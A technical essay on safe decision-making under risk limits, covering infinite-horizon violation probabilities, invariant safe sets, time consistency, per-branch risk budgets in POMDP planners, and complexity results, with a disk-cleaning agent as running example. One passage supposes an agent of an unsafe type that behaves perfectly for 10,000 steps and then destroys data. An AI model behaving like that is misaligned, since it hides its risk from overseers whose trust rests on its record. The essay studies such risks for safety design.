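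A remaining problem is that designers usually want to discount the reward but not the risk, and stationary policies may then be far from optimal. In the earlier example of the server with quick and gentle commands, suppose the concern is data loss instead of slowdown. Each quick command has a 0.0001 probability of destroying data, and gentle commands have none. Under a discounted limit of 1% at γ = 0.99, the agent may send quick commands for ever, and will eventually destroy the data. Under an undiscounted limit of 1%, any stationary policy that ever uses the quick command fails, because even a small fixed probability of using it eventually leads to a loss. The only stationary policy that meets this limit is to send gentle commands for ever, which frees 400 discounted gigabytes.

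A policy that counts its commands can do much better by sending 100 quick ones, at a combined risk of just under 1%, and gentle ones from then on. This frees about 776 discounted gigabytes, nearly twice as much, and meets the limit over an infinite horizon. It makes sense to take the risk early because early rewards have the most weight. The policy works only because the gentle command carries no risk. If each gentle command had even a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying data, no policy on this server could meet the limit.

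## When can a safety limit hold with high probability forever?

An agent can meet a limit on its lifetime probability of a violation only if its hazards have a finite sum. A constant hazard, however small, has an infinite sum, so a one-in-a-billion risk on every gentle command would rule out all policies. In a model with finitely many states and actions, the agent also needs a set of safe states where it can stay without any risk.

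### Adding up the hazards

Let $h_t$ be the hazard at step $t$, counting from 1. To be safe through step $T$, the agent has to get through step 1, then through step 2 given that it got through step 1, and so on:

$$\Pr(\text{no violation by step } T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

The steps need not be independent, because each hazard is conditional on no earlier violation. As $T$ grows, the product falls towards the probability of never violating. That limit is positive exactly when every $h_t$ is below 1 and $\sum_t h_t$ is finite.

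Since $1-h\le e^{-h}$, the product is at most $e^{-\sum h_t}$, which tends to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step $N$ add up to less than one half. The product of the factors after $N$ is at least 1 minus the sum of those hazards, so it is more than one half. The first $N$ factors are all positive, so the whole product is positive.

By the same inequalities, a sum of at most δ is enough to meet the limit, and no policy can meet it with a sum above $-\ln(1-\delta)$, which is 0.0513 when δ is 5%. At a constant hazard of 0.0001 per step, the probability of a violation is 4.99% after 512 steps and passes 5% at step 513. An agent that acts once a minute reaches that step in about eight and a half hours. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 100 extends the time to about 36 days.

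Even if the hazard tends to zero, a violation can still occur eventually with probability 1. If $h_t=0.01/t$, the hazard is 1% at the first step and one in a million by step 10,000. But the probability that a violation has occurred passes 5% at step 94, reaches 13% after a million steps and tends to 1, because the sum of $1/t$ grows without bound.

If the hazard never rises, we can test whether it is falling fast enough. Each of the first $t$ hazards is at least $h_t$, so $t\,h_t$ can't exceed the total of 0.0513. An agent that has acted once a minute for two years must have a hazard below about one in 20 million.

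### Work or park

Suppose that at each step the disk-cleaning agent can either work, which earns 1 and has a hazard of 0.0001, or park by switching to read-only access, which is perfectly safe and earns nothing. A violation ends the run. Let $N$ be the number of steps on which the agent works, including any step that causes the violation. Each working step contributes 0.0001 times the probability that the agent gets that far and chooses to work, so

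$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\sum_{t}0.0001\,\Pr(\text{the agent works at step }t)=0.0001\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

With δ = 0.05, the expected number of working steps is therefore at most 0.05/0.0001 = 500, however the agent spaces out its work. This holds for every policy, including randomized policies and those that use the full history. Without the limit, the agent could work at every step and complete an expected 10,000 working steps before a violation, so the 5% limit reduces the maximum expected work by 95%.

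One way to reach an expected 500 steps of work is to work for 512 steps, work for one more with probability 91%, and then park for good. Another is to choose at random at the start, working until a violation occurs in 5% of runs and parking immediately in the other 95%. Both policies have a 5% probability of violation and the same expected amount of work. But under the second, most runs do no work, and every run that does any work ends in a violation. Anyone who wants the first kind of behaviour has to specify it separately.

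More generally, if every productive action has a hazard of at least $h_{\min}$, the expected number of productive steps is at most $\delta/h_{\min}$. This limit rises only if someone raises $\delta$ or makes the work safer. Reducing the hazard tenfold, for example, raises the limit from 500 steps to 5,000.

### Why the agent needs a safe place to stay

Parking solves the problem because it has no hazard. Tkachev and Abate (2014), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, showed that something similar is necessary in a wide class of models. Their result applies to a process without choices, such as an agent with a fixed policy, when the set of safe states is compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded) and the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current one. Such a process can stay safe forever with positive probability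 from some state if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty *absorbing* subset, which the process never leaves once inside. If there is no such subset, a violation is certain from every starting state, and the probability of surviving $n$ steps shrinks at least geometrically with $n$.

*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions. It replaces the absorbing subset with an *invariant safe set*, a set of safe states where the agent always has at least one action that keeps the process in the set with probability one. If a compact safe set contains no invariant safe set, then under similar continuity conditions the process eventually leaves the compact set with probability one under every policy, including those that use the whole history.

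For finitely many states and actions, the proof takes only a few lines. It follows an argument that Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use for continuous systems without choices. Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of staying safe for ever from state $s$, with $V(s)=0$ if $s$ is unsafe. Suppose $V$ is positive somewhere, and let $m$ be its largest value. If $V(s)=m$ and $a$ is the best action in $s$, then

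$$m=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of numbers that are all at most $m$, so it can equal $m$ only if $V(s')=m$ for every state $s'$ to which the action can lead. So in each state where $V=m$, the agent has an action that leads only to states where $V=m$. These states are all safe because $m$ is positive, so they form an invariant safe set. An agent that always takes such actions never leaves the set, so $m$ is 1. Therefore, in a finite model, either a violation is certain from every state or the agent can stay safe forever with certainty from at least one state.

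You can find the largest invariant safe set in a finite model by starting with all the safe states and deleting each state in which every action has some probability of leaving the states that remain. You repeat this until no more states can be deleted.

If no states remain, the order of deletion also gives an upper bound on the probability of staying safe over time. Let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the model and $n$ the number of rounds of deletion. From a deleted state, every action leads with probability at least $p$ to an unsafe state or to a state deleted in an earlier round. Whatever the agent does, the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is therefore at least $p^n$. The probability of avoiding a violation for $jn$ steps is at most $(1-p^n)^j$, which tends to zero as $j$ grows.

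Suppose a scheduler restarts the parked agent every morning with full permissions, and the command that parks it again has a hazard of 0.0001. Parking looks safe at every step of the day, but the test's first round deletes the restarted state, the next deletes the parked state one minute before the restart, and later rounds work backwards through the day until no states are left. The 5% budget still runs out, but after 513 days instead of 513 minutes, because the agent takes one risk a day instead of one a minute.

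An agent that starts outside the invariant safe set must reach it to stay safe forever. Tkachev and Abate show, under a somewhat stronger continuity condition that finite models always satisfy, that a run which stays safe forever enters the largest absorbing subset with probability one. A similar result holds in finite models where the agent chooses actions, because each visit to a deleted state leads to a violation soon afterwards with probability at least $p^n$, so a run that keeps returning to such states is certain to violate. The highest probability of staying safe forever therefore equals the highest probability of reaching the invariant safe set without a violation on the way. If the agent can park only after a handover that destroys data 2% of the time, it can meet a 5% limit but not a 1% limit, however well it behaves afterwards.

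Continuous systems are harder. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a 2021 survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, lists computing the absorbing sets of these systems as an open problem. The certification method of Wu and colleagues needs only an invariant set inside the safe set, not the largest one, and bounds the probability of reaching that invariant set.

The compactness condition rules out a different way of staying safe. In one of Tkachev and Abate's examples, the state is a position on a line, and each step multiplies it by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, and zero is an absorbing state. If the standard deviation is 1, the distance from zero roughly halves in a typical step, so a run that starts close to zero has a good chance of approaching it without ever leaving the safe set. A run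 that starts elsewhere lands exactly on zero with probability zero, so removing zero from the safe set doesn't change the run's probability of staying safe forever. But the safe set is then no longer compact and contains no absorbing subset. The process stays safe by approaching zero without reaching it, and its hazard shrinks fast enough along the way to have a finite sum.

### The remaining risk on runs that stay safe

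A more general result needs no assumption about states or continuity. Let $R_t$ be the probability that a violation ever occurs, given the full history up to step $t$. If the history shows whether a violation has occurred, Lévy's zero-one law implies that, with probability one, $R_t$ tends to 1 on runs with a violation and to 0 on runs without one. If an agent destroys the last copy of a file without noticing, its own risk estimate may never converge to either value.

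The averages show why the law is plausible. Let $F_t$ be the probability of a violation by step $t$ and $F$ its limit. Among the runs still safe after step $t$, the fraction that will violate later is

$$\frac{F-F_t}{1-F_t}.$$

If $F$ is below 1, this fraction tends to zero as $F_t$ approaches $F$. This result is an average over the surviving runs, and Lévy's law extends it to almost every one of them.

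It follows that an agent whose remaining risk never falls below some fixed level is certain to violate the safety limit eventually. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, there is always at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent will eventually destroy the company's database. Then it will destroy the database with probability one. The risk doesn't have to be constant or regular. It could all lie in rare episodes years apart, as long as the total chance of destruction in future episodes never falls below one in a thousand.

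The law also gives a second way to derive the invariant safe set. In a finite model, if the policy depends only on the current state, the remaining risk also depends only on that state, so it can take only finitely many values. It can therefore tend to zero only by reaching zero, after which the agent stays in states from which a violation is impossible.

However, a long safe record does not prove that the remaining risk is low. The law describes the limit but not the speed of convergence, so an agent that has run safely for a year could still have nearly all its risk ahead of it.

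### How the hazard can fall fast enough

The simplest way to obtain a finite sum is to do a limited amount of risky work and then retire to an invariant safe set. The agent may still be able to do useful work there. In the server example, the gentle commands free 4 gigabytes at a time with no risk to the data, so the agent can keep sending them forever. If all useful work is risky, though, retiring ends useful work, and the ceiling of $\delta/h_{\min}$ applies.

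An agent can also keep working if it grows safer on a suitable schedule. One such schedule is

$$h_t\le\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2},$$

which adds up to exactly δ because $\sum_{t\ge1}1/t^2=\pi^2/6$. With a 5% budget, it allows a hazard of 3% at the first step, 0.03% at the tenth and about 3 in 100 million at the thousandth. It uses 61% of the budget on the first step. That is wasteful if the early steps are no more valuable than later ones, and a designer can choose any other non-negative sequence with the same sum.

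Whether an agent can follow such a schedule depends on how it can reduce its risk. Suppose it can ask for any number of independent reviews before each command, and each review catches 90% of the remaining mistakes. Starting from a hazard of 0.0001, it needs 4 reviews at step 1,000 to keep to the schedule, 10 at step one million and 16 at step one billion. These are modest numbers for permanent safety, but they depend on the reviews being independent. If all the reviewers miss the same kind of fatal mistake, and it occurs once in a billion commands, extra reviews can't reduce the hazard below one in a billion, and its sum over all steps is infinite again.

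Slowing down can help more than the work-or-park example suggests. In that example, half as much work means half as much risk. Suppose instead that the agent can work at any speed $u$ from 0 to 1, earning $u$ per step at a hazard of $0.0001u^2$. Halving the speed now cuts the risk per step to a quarter. A schedule of speeds meets the 5% limit if $\sum u_t^2\le500$. The schedule $u_t=1/t$ meets it, since its squares add up to only about 1.64, yet its total work $\sum 1/t$ grows without bound, so total work is no longer capped at 500.

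The average speed still has to tend to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an agent that follows any fixed schedule within the limit can complete at most about $\sqrt{513\,T}$ units of work in $T$ steps. In the first million steps, that is about 23,000 units, or an average of 2.3% of full speed. The example agrees with the invariant-set theorem, because an agent at speed zero is parked.

### When the risk is a fixed unknown fact

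The hazard can also fall without any change in the agent's behaviour. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is of an unsafe type, perhaps because of a flaw in its training, and that this type has a 1% hazard at every step. Otherwise, the agent is of a type that never violates the limit. The hazard at the first step is 5% × 1% = 0.05%. As the safe record lengthens, the unsafe type becomes less likely, because an agent of that type would probably have violated the limit by now.

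| Safe steps so far | Probability of the unsafe type | Hazard at the next step | Probability of a violation by now | The same, at a constant hazard of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.0005 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.00019 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.035% | 0.0000035 | 4.97% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002% | 0.00000002 | 5.0% | 39% |

The last two columns describe agents with the same hazard at the first step but very different lifetime risks. The uncertain agent violates the limit in at most 5% of runs, even if it works at every step forever, while the agent with the constant hazard is certain to violate it eventually. We can therefore infer little about lifetime risk from the risk per step unless we also know whether the risk recurs or is settled at the start.

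Good behaviour is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe agent would have behaved worse. If the unsafe type acts perfectly until step 10,000 and then destroys the data, the probability that the agent is unsafe is still 5% after 9,999 safe steps. The lifetime risk is also still 5%, so the agent meets the same limit even though its record gives no evidence of which type it is.

The fact also has to stay fixed. If a company replaces the agent every month with a new version that has its own independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the risk recurs each month instead of being settled at the start. After 14 versions, the probability that at least one was unsafe is 51%.

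Finally, the safe type has to be perfectly safe. Suppose instead that the agent has a constant but unknown hazard, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After $t$ safe steps, the hazard at the next step is $1/(t+2)$. Confidence in the agent grows with every safe step, but the probability of surviving $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, which tends to zero. In general, if the hazard is constant but unknown, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability that the hazard is zero, so learning that it is probably very small doesn't help over an infinite horizon.

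### Can any real hazard be zero?

Engineers may well object that no safety limit can hold with high probability forever. Disks fail, colleagues approve the wrong command, and even an idle agent runs on software with bugs. If some hazard always remains, every real agent exceeds any limit below 100% on its lifetime probability of failure, so such a limit can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones.

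The mathematics supports the objection. Tkachev and Abate take a process that can stay safe forever and add, at every step, a tiny probability of jumping somewhere that may be unsafe. The highest probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0, however small the added probability is. They add that if the transition probabilities are estimated from measurements alone, a negligible adjustment to the estimates is enough to remove every absorbing subset. Finite data can't distinguish a hazard of zero from a sufficiently small positive one, so the claim that a real system has an invariant safe set always depends partly on knowledge of how the system works.

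Over a finite period, however, a tiny hazard can have little effect. If parking has a hazard of one in a billion per minute, a parked agent takes about 98 years to use up a 5% budget. If the limit covers ten years, the agent in the work-or-park example should reserve about half a percentage point of its budget for the time it spends parked. That leaves enough for about 450 expected working steps, compared with 500 when parking is perfectly safe. Over an infinite horizon, the same hazard means that no policy can satisfy the limit.

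This is a good reason to state limits for real systems over a finite term or as a rate. Wu and colleagues note that safety over a finite time is often enough for tasks with a definite mission, although many applications need a guarantee for as long as the system runs, with no planned end. An infinite-horizon model is still a useful approximation for those applications. If the true probability of a violation at each step exceeds the modelled probability by at most one in a billion, whatever the history, then a modelled 95% guarantee of staying safe forever implies at least a 94% chance of staying safe for ten million steps.

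An agent could satisfy a limit that covers only the next ten years by postponing the disaster to the eleventh. In an example that Tkachev and colleagues adapt from the literature, the agent begins by choosing any whole number, and the process then counts down from it by one at each step until it reaches the state to be avoided. The agent can be certain of staying safe for any finite term by choosing a large enough number, but every choice eventually leads to a violation. The limit must therefore also require the agent to finish each term in a state from which it can meet the limit for the next. Even then, an agent that uses up a new 5% risk budget in each term is more likely than not to have committed a violation after 14 terms.

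A rate limit avoids the problem of postponement because it applies at every step, so the countdown breaks it when the violation arrives. But it still allows an eventual violation. If the hazard may not exceed 0.00001 per step, the agent in the work-or-park example can work on a randomly chosen 10% of steps for as long as it lasts. The expected number of working steps before a violation is 10,000, the same as with no limit, but spread over ten times as long. A rate limit makes sense for violations that someone can repair. If the violation is the loss of the only copy of a database, choosing the rate in effect means choosing how long the data should be expected to last.

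## Does the limit still bind once the agent has started acting?

The work-or-park agent can meet its 5% limit by tossing a weighted coin at the start, then working forever in 5% of runs and parking immediately in the rest. If the coin comes up "work", the agent is certain to destroy the data eventually, and the limit does not prevent this.

A limit set at the start constrains the average risk over all possible histories, but constrains any single history only loosely. Let $R_t$ again be the probability that a violation ever occurs, given the history up to step $t$. $R_t$ can rise on some histories as long as it falls on others, because its average over all histories never changes. By Ville's inequality, $R_t$ reaches a level $x$ in at most a fraction $\delta/x$ of runs. If $\delta$ is 5%, for example, $R_t$ reaches 50% in at most 10% of runs.

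A company with a thousand such agents would lose about 50 databases whether the agents tossed coins or worked for 512 steps and then parked. But after the coin tosses, the company could identify the roughly 50 agents that were certain to cause a loss, and at one step a minute it would have about a week, on average, to stop each of them. If the agents worked and then parked, each agent's remaining risk would stay at or below 5% until it caused a loss.

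### Optimal at the start, not optimal later

In problems without limits, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to, which is Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* contains a small process with a limit where the only optimal policy violates this principle, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* gives the calculations.

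The limit allows the process to spend at most 12.5% of its steps in bad states, in expectation. The process moves with equal probability to a class of states that earns nothing and is bad on 20% of steps, or to a state $y$, where the agent makes its only choice. Action $a$ earns \$10 a step, with bad states on at most 5% of steps. Action $b$ earns \$20 a step, with bad states on 10%. An agent that started at $y$ would choose $b$, which is within the limit. An agent that starts before the random move must choose $a$, because $b$ would bring the overall average to 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%. It earns \$10 a step less as a result, even though it knows by then that it has reached $y$ and avoided the other states.

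In general, if a branch has probability $p$ and the other branches have an average cost of $m$, a limit of $d$ at the start leaves that branch an allowance of

$$\frac{d-(1-p)\,m}{p}.$$

The allowance at $y$ is (12.5% − 10%)/0.5 = 5%, so only action $a$ is allowed. On the "work" branch of the coin toss, $p$ is 5% and $m$ is zero, so the allowance is 100%. The limit therefore becomes tighter for an agent that has avoided bad luck, and disappears on a sufficiently improbable branch.

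*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* proves that the original policy remains optimal at $y$ if this residual allowance replaces the original limit. According to the paper, Haviv would probably not be satisfied. The remaining objection concerns *time consistency*, a principle the paper takes from Shapiro's work on stochastic programming. It requires that decisions not depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. Haviv prefers a limit on the average within each run, which avoids the problem. In this example, though, no policy can keep every run below 12.5%, because half the runs go to the bad class whatever the agent does.

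Hidden state makes such cases common, because the risk of continuing depends on what the agent observes. Ho and colleagues give an example in which a rover must cross a cave with an expected cost of at most 5. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would do damage with a cost of 10. If the rover heads for tunnel A, it gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of continuing is then 8 if the reading is "rocky" and 2 if it is "clear". Continuing regardless of the reading costs 5 on average and earns a reward of 12, while choosing tunnel B at the outset also costs 5 but earns 10.

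The optimal policy is therefore to go through tunnel A whatever the reading. In half of all runs, the rover continues at an expected cost of 8, although it could still divert to tunnel B at a cost within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They note that restricting the rover to deterministic policies doesn't help, since this policy is already deterministic.

If the rover replans after a "rocky" reading, it diverts to tunnel B. That protects the wheels, but the rover chose its first move assuming it would go through tunnel A. In the experiments, a planner that replanned at every step earned 6.12, less than the 10 it could have earned by taking tunnel B from the start.

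### How risk passes from one belief to the next

The disk-cleaning agent can behave in the same way. Its search reports no backup in 12.5% of runs, and the folder is then the only copy with probability 64%, compared with 2.3% after "backup found". Deleting the folder only after "backup found" uses 2 percentage points of a 5% limit on deleting the only copy. The remaining 3 points allow the agent to delete the only copy in up to 24% of the runs where the search reports no backup. If searching is quick and asking a colleague is slow, the best policy uses this allowance by deleting the folder in 37.5% of those runs. The agent therefore sometimes deletes a folder just after learning that it is probably the only copy.

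Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived a quantity that keeps track of such risks when the state is hidden. The *execution risk* of a policy at a belief $b$, written $\mathrm{er}(b)$, is the probability of a violation now or later. If $r(b)$ is the probability that the current state is already unsafe, then

$$\mathrm{er}(b)=r(b)+\big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_o p_o\,\mathrm{er}(b_o).$$

Here $p_o$ is the probability of observing $o$ next, given that the current state is safe, and $b_o$ is the belief after updating the safe part of $b$ on $o$. Leaving out the unsafe part avoids counting a violation twice. For the disk-cleaning agent, the two branches contribute 0.875 × 2.3% and 0.125 × 24%, which add up to 5%.

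If the execution risk at $b$ must not exceed $\Delta$, rearranging the equation gives the most that a particular successor $b_i$ may have:

$$\mathrm{er}(b_i)\le\frac{1}{p_i}\left(\frac{\Delta-r(b)}{1-r(b)}-\sum_{j\ne i}p_j\,\mathrm{er}(b_j)\right).$$

This is the residual allowance again, with the agent's current risk subtracted first. Santana and colleagues' search algorithm, RAO\*, builds a tree of future beliefs and uses lower bounds on execution risk to discard actions that are certain to be too risky. An action can pass this test and still break the limit, as *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* points out, so the planner must also check the remaining actions. Stopping the search early can also produce a policy that breaks the limit. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*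 (2018) gives an example where an unexplored branch counts as having no risk, so a policy with a true risk of 3/4 appears to meet a limit of 2/3.

RAO\* finds deterministic policies for a finite horizon. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) uses an infinite-horizon version,

$$\rho=1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p_k)\Big],$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of failure at step $k$ given the belief at that step. The paper rules out discounting, because risk matters throughout the plan, and describes this measure as time-consistent. However, a time-consistent measure doesn't make a limit at the start bind later. If an agent works forever after some first observation that has a 5% probability, and parks otherwise, its $\rho$ is exactly 5%.

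### Charging each branch for the risk it has taken

Ho and colleagues propose to apply the limit at every history that the agent can reach. The expected cost already charged, plus the expected cost still to come, must stay within $d$. Equivalently, the agent carries a balance $d_t$, which starts at $d_0=d$. It works like the remaining budget of Wachi and colleagues, but each step deducts the cost expected at the current belief instead of the actual cost:

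$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

and the expected future cost may never exceed this balance. They call the result a *recursively constrained POMDP*.

The agent can calculate this balance without seeing its costs, because the deduction depends only on its belief and action. But the agent never corrects the balance in light of later evidence. If a command had a 2% chance of destroying data, the deduction remains 0.02 even when the next output shows that the data is gone.

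In the cave, a "rocky" reading leaves the balance at 5, so the rover may not go on, because the expected cost of doing so is 8. The best remaining policy is to take tunnel B from the start and earn 10. The disk-cleaning agent may delete the folder after "backup found", when the risk of losing data is 2.3%, but not after "no backup found", when it is 64%. The agent now asks a colleague in 12.5% of runs instead of 7.8%, and the overall probability of losing data falls from 5% to 2%.

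Bellman's principle holds again when the state consists of both the belief and the balance. Ho and colleagues also prove that if at least one policy meets these limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. Each option the agent could randomize between now has to fit within the balance by itself, so the agent may as well choose the best one.

If the agent carried forward the allowance that the original plan gave to each branch, replanning would reproduce that plan, including the 24% risk to the only copy. Ho and colleagues' balance prevents this because a branch doesn't gain any budget from being improbable.

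They ran their own algorithm and five other planners on six problems. Three of these planners show how the form of the limit affects the results. The first is a standard planner that applies an expected-cost limit only at the start. The second is the same planner, but it replans at every step using the current belief and the remaining budget. The third is their own algorithm, which applies the limit on every branch. The table gives the mean reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the balance fell below zero.

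| Problem | Limit at the start | Limit at the start, with replanning | Limit on every branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger (finding the safe door) | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
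| Larger cave | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

The middle column is the most surprising. The replanning agent knew its remaining budget but still overspent in five of the six problems, because each new plan again had to respect the budget only on average. A plan could therefore risk overspending in some runs as long as it spent less in others.

In the five problems with positive rewards, the limit on every branch reduced the reward by between 2%, in the medium rock-sampling problem, and 39%, in the large one. In the tiger problem, the reward fell from −1.69 to −5.75. Some of the lost reward is probably due to the algorithm, which had only 300 seconds and searches large problems slowly. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it had no effect, their algorithm earned a reward of 14.9 on the medium rock-sampling problem, while a planner for unconstrained problems earned 23.9.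 The algorithm may never finish, but if it does, its solution is within the chosen tolerance of the optimum.

### Limits on the sequence of beliefs

Zhitnikov and Indelman want to constrain the beliefs themselves. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* gives the example of an action that leads to one of three equally likely observations, after which the robot is safe with probability 10%, 100% and 100%. The average is 70%, so the action satisfies an ordinary chance constraint that requires 70%, even though after the first observation the robot is 90% likely to have hit something.

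They require instead that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every belief in the future sequence gives the safe states a probability of at least $q$:

$$\Pr\big(\Pr(s_t\in G\mid b_t)\ge q\ \text{for every } t\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The threshold $q$ sets how sure the robot must be of its safety on an acceptable branch, and $\varepsilon$ sets how many branches may be unacceptable. With $q$ = 70%, the action in the example fails at $\varepsilon$ = 0 but passes at $\varepsilon$ = 1/3. At $\varepsilon$ = 0, the limit is easy to enforce within the planner's sampled tree. The planner deletes any action that can lead to a belief below the threshold, and every remaining policy is acceptable.

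Zhitnikov and Indelman also criticize the ordinary chance constraint for becoming stricter as the horizon grows. To be safe throughout 1,000 steps with probability 99%, a robot has to be about 99.999% safe at each step. This strictness may be undesirable for a robot that replans over short horizons, but for an agent that runs indefinitely and can cause irreversible harm, it is the purpose of the limit. A threshold of 99% on each belief would allow a 1% risk at every step, and if those risks were independent, a violation within 1,000 steps would be nearly certain. Their constraint prevents the agent from knowingly entering a very dangerous branch, but it doesn't limit lifetime risk.

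In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025) remove dangerous actions, and their effect on the estimated rewards, while the planner is still building its tree. They observe that if a planner applies a limit only at the start of each plan, the robot will wrongly predict its own future behaviour, because it will apply the limit again when it next plans. They credit Ho and colleagues with fixing this.

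### A new budget for every plan

An agent can also make the opposite mistake by resetting its risk budget every time it replans. Suppose the work-or-park agent replans at every step with a full 5% budget. Each plan is to work for 512 steps and then park, at a risk of 5%. But the agent carries out only the first step before it replans, so it always has 512 steps left and never parks. It is therefore certain to destroy the data eventually, even though every plan it makes meets the limit.

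Replanning less often barely helps. Even if the agent gets a new budget only when it has used up the last one, a violation is more likely than not after 14 budgets, which last about five days at one step a minute.

A limit on lifetime risk can permit a finite amount of work only if the agent remembers risks that came to nothing. There is a reasonable argument for renewing the budget instead, since under Shapiro's definition of time consistency, scenarios that can no longer happen should not affect what the agent does now. But after 512 safe steps, the server is exactly as it was at the start, so an agent that followed this definition would have to treat step 512 like step 1 and work at both or at neither. For irreversible harm, that seems a good reason to reject this form of time consistency.

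Planners for large problems often plan over a short horizon, then repeat. Ayton and Williams (2018) point out in *Vulcan* that this can satisfy a risk limit within each horizon but doesn't guarantee that the agent will be able to satisfy it afterwards, unless the planner also estimates the later risk. Passing the remaining risk allowance from one plan to the next solves the work-or-park case. If each working step uses 0.0001 of it, the allowance reaches zero after 500 steps and the agent has to park.

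### What it costs to bind every branch

The usual objection to limiting every branch is that it wastes reward. Ayton and Williams found the loss to be small in problems with a visible state and a finite horizon. They test each complete safe history by itself. If $r_i$ is the probability of failure at step $i$ of the history, the test is

$$\frac{1-\prod_i(1-r_i)}{\prod_i(1-r_i)}\le\delta.$$

The paper proves that the average of the left-hand side over all histories, with failed histories counted as zero, equals the execution risk. So if every safe history passes the test, the policy meets the limit. The test also excludes some policies that meet the limit, which reduced the reward by a few per cent on average, but the planner can apply it to each history without the rest of the policy. The paper's algorithm ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore the whole state space.

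The work-or-park example gives similar losses:

| Rule | Steps worked if nothing goes wrong | Probability of a violation | Expected working steps | Highest remaining risk before a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit at the start, work first | 512 or 513 | 5.0% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 5% limit at the start, coin toss | None, or no end | 5.0% | 500 | 100% |
| Balance of Ho and colleagues | 500 | 4.9% | 488 | 4.9% |
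| Test of Ayton and Williams | 487 | 4.8% | 475 | 4.8% |
| New 5% budget at every step | No end | 100% | 10,000 | 100% |

Applying the limit to every branch reduces the expected work here by 2% to 5% and rules out the coin toss. The reduction is much larger if most of the reward comes from dangerous branches, as in some of the problems that Ho and colleagues tested.

Infeasibility is the more serious objection. Suppose the agent has to install an urgent security patch that destroys the data on 2% of servers. It can first run a diagnostic to find out whether its server is among the one in ten where the patch has a 20% chance of destroying the data, or among the rest, where the patch is harmless. If it skips the diagnostic, there is only one branch, with a risk of 2%, well within a 5% limit. If it runs the diagnostic, it may end up on a branch with a 20% risk and no safer action. Under the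 rule of Ho and colleagues, any action that can lead to such a branch is inadmissible, however improbable the branch. The agent must therefore skip the diagnostic, even though a bad result would have let it warn somebody.

A limit applied only at the start never has this effect, because an agent that can ignore information can't do worse by having it. One compromise keeps the 5% limit at the start and adds a rule for the branches. On each branch, the agent must stay within its balance if some action allows this, and otherwise must take the action with the lowest risk. The agent can then run the diagnostic and install the patch at the same overall risk of 2%, while the disk-cleaning agent still has to ask a colleague when it finds no backup.

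## Can a policy that meets the limit be computed when the true state is hidden?

If the state is hidden and the agent has no end date, no algorithm can determine for every model whether some policy meets a given limit on lifetime risk. Limits that must hold on every run are easier, because they depend only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. A fixed end date also helps, although the computation can still be enormous.

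### When the state is visible

When the state is visible, adding a "violated" state turns a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state into a limit on expected cost. A linear program can often handle that limit, but only if the policy may randomise.

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent will receive one of three jobs, with equal probability, and can accept or decline it. The overall risk of destroying data must not exceed 3%.

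| Job | Value | Risk of destroying data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6% |
| B | 7 | 5% |
| C | 6 | 4% |

The best deterministic policy accepts B and C but declines A. Its risk is (5% + 4%)/3 = 3%, and its average value is 13/3, or about 4.3. Job A has the best ratio of value to risk, but accepting it leaves too little budget for B or C. A randomised policy can accept A every time and C three quarters of the time, for an average value of about 4.8 at the same risk.

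With three jobs there are eight combinations to check, and each further job doubles the number. Choosing the best combination within the limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. In *Approximability of Constant-Horizon Constrained POMDP*, Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019) use the knapsack problem to prove that finding the best deterministic plan under a high-probability limit is NP-hard, even with visible states and only two steps.

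Randomising the policy doesn't make the problem easier if the limit applies to a cost that builds up over the run. Suppose the agent considers a series of jobs, each of which slows the server by a known amount, and the total slowdown must stay within a budget on every run. Choosing which jobs to accept is then a knapsack problem on each run. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), the problem is NP-hard for every standard type of limit except expected cost, even for randomised policies.

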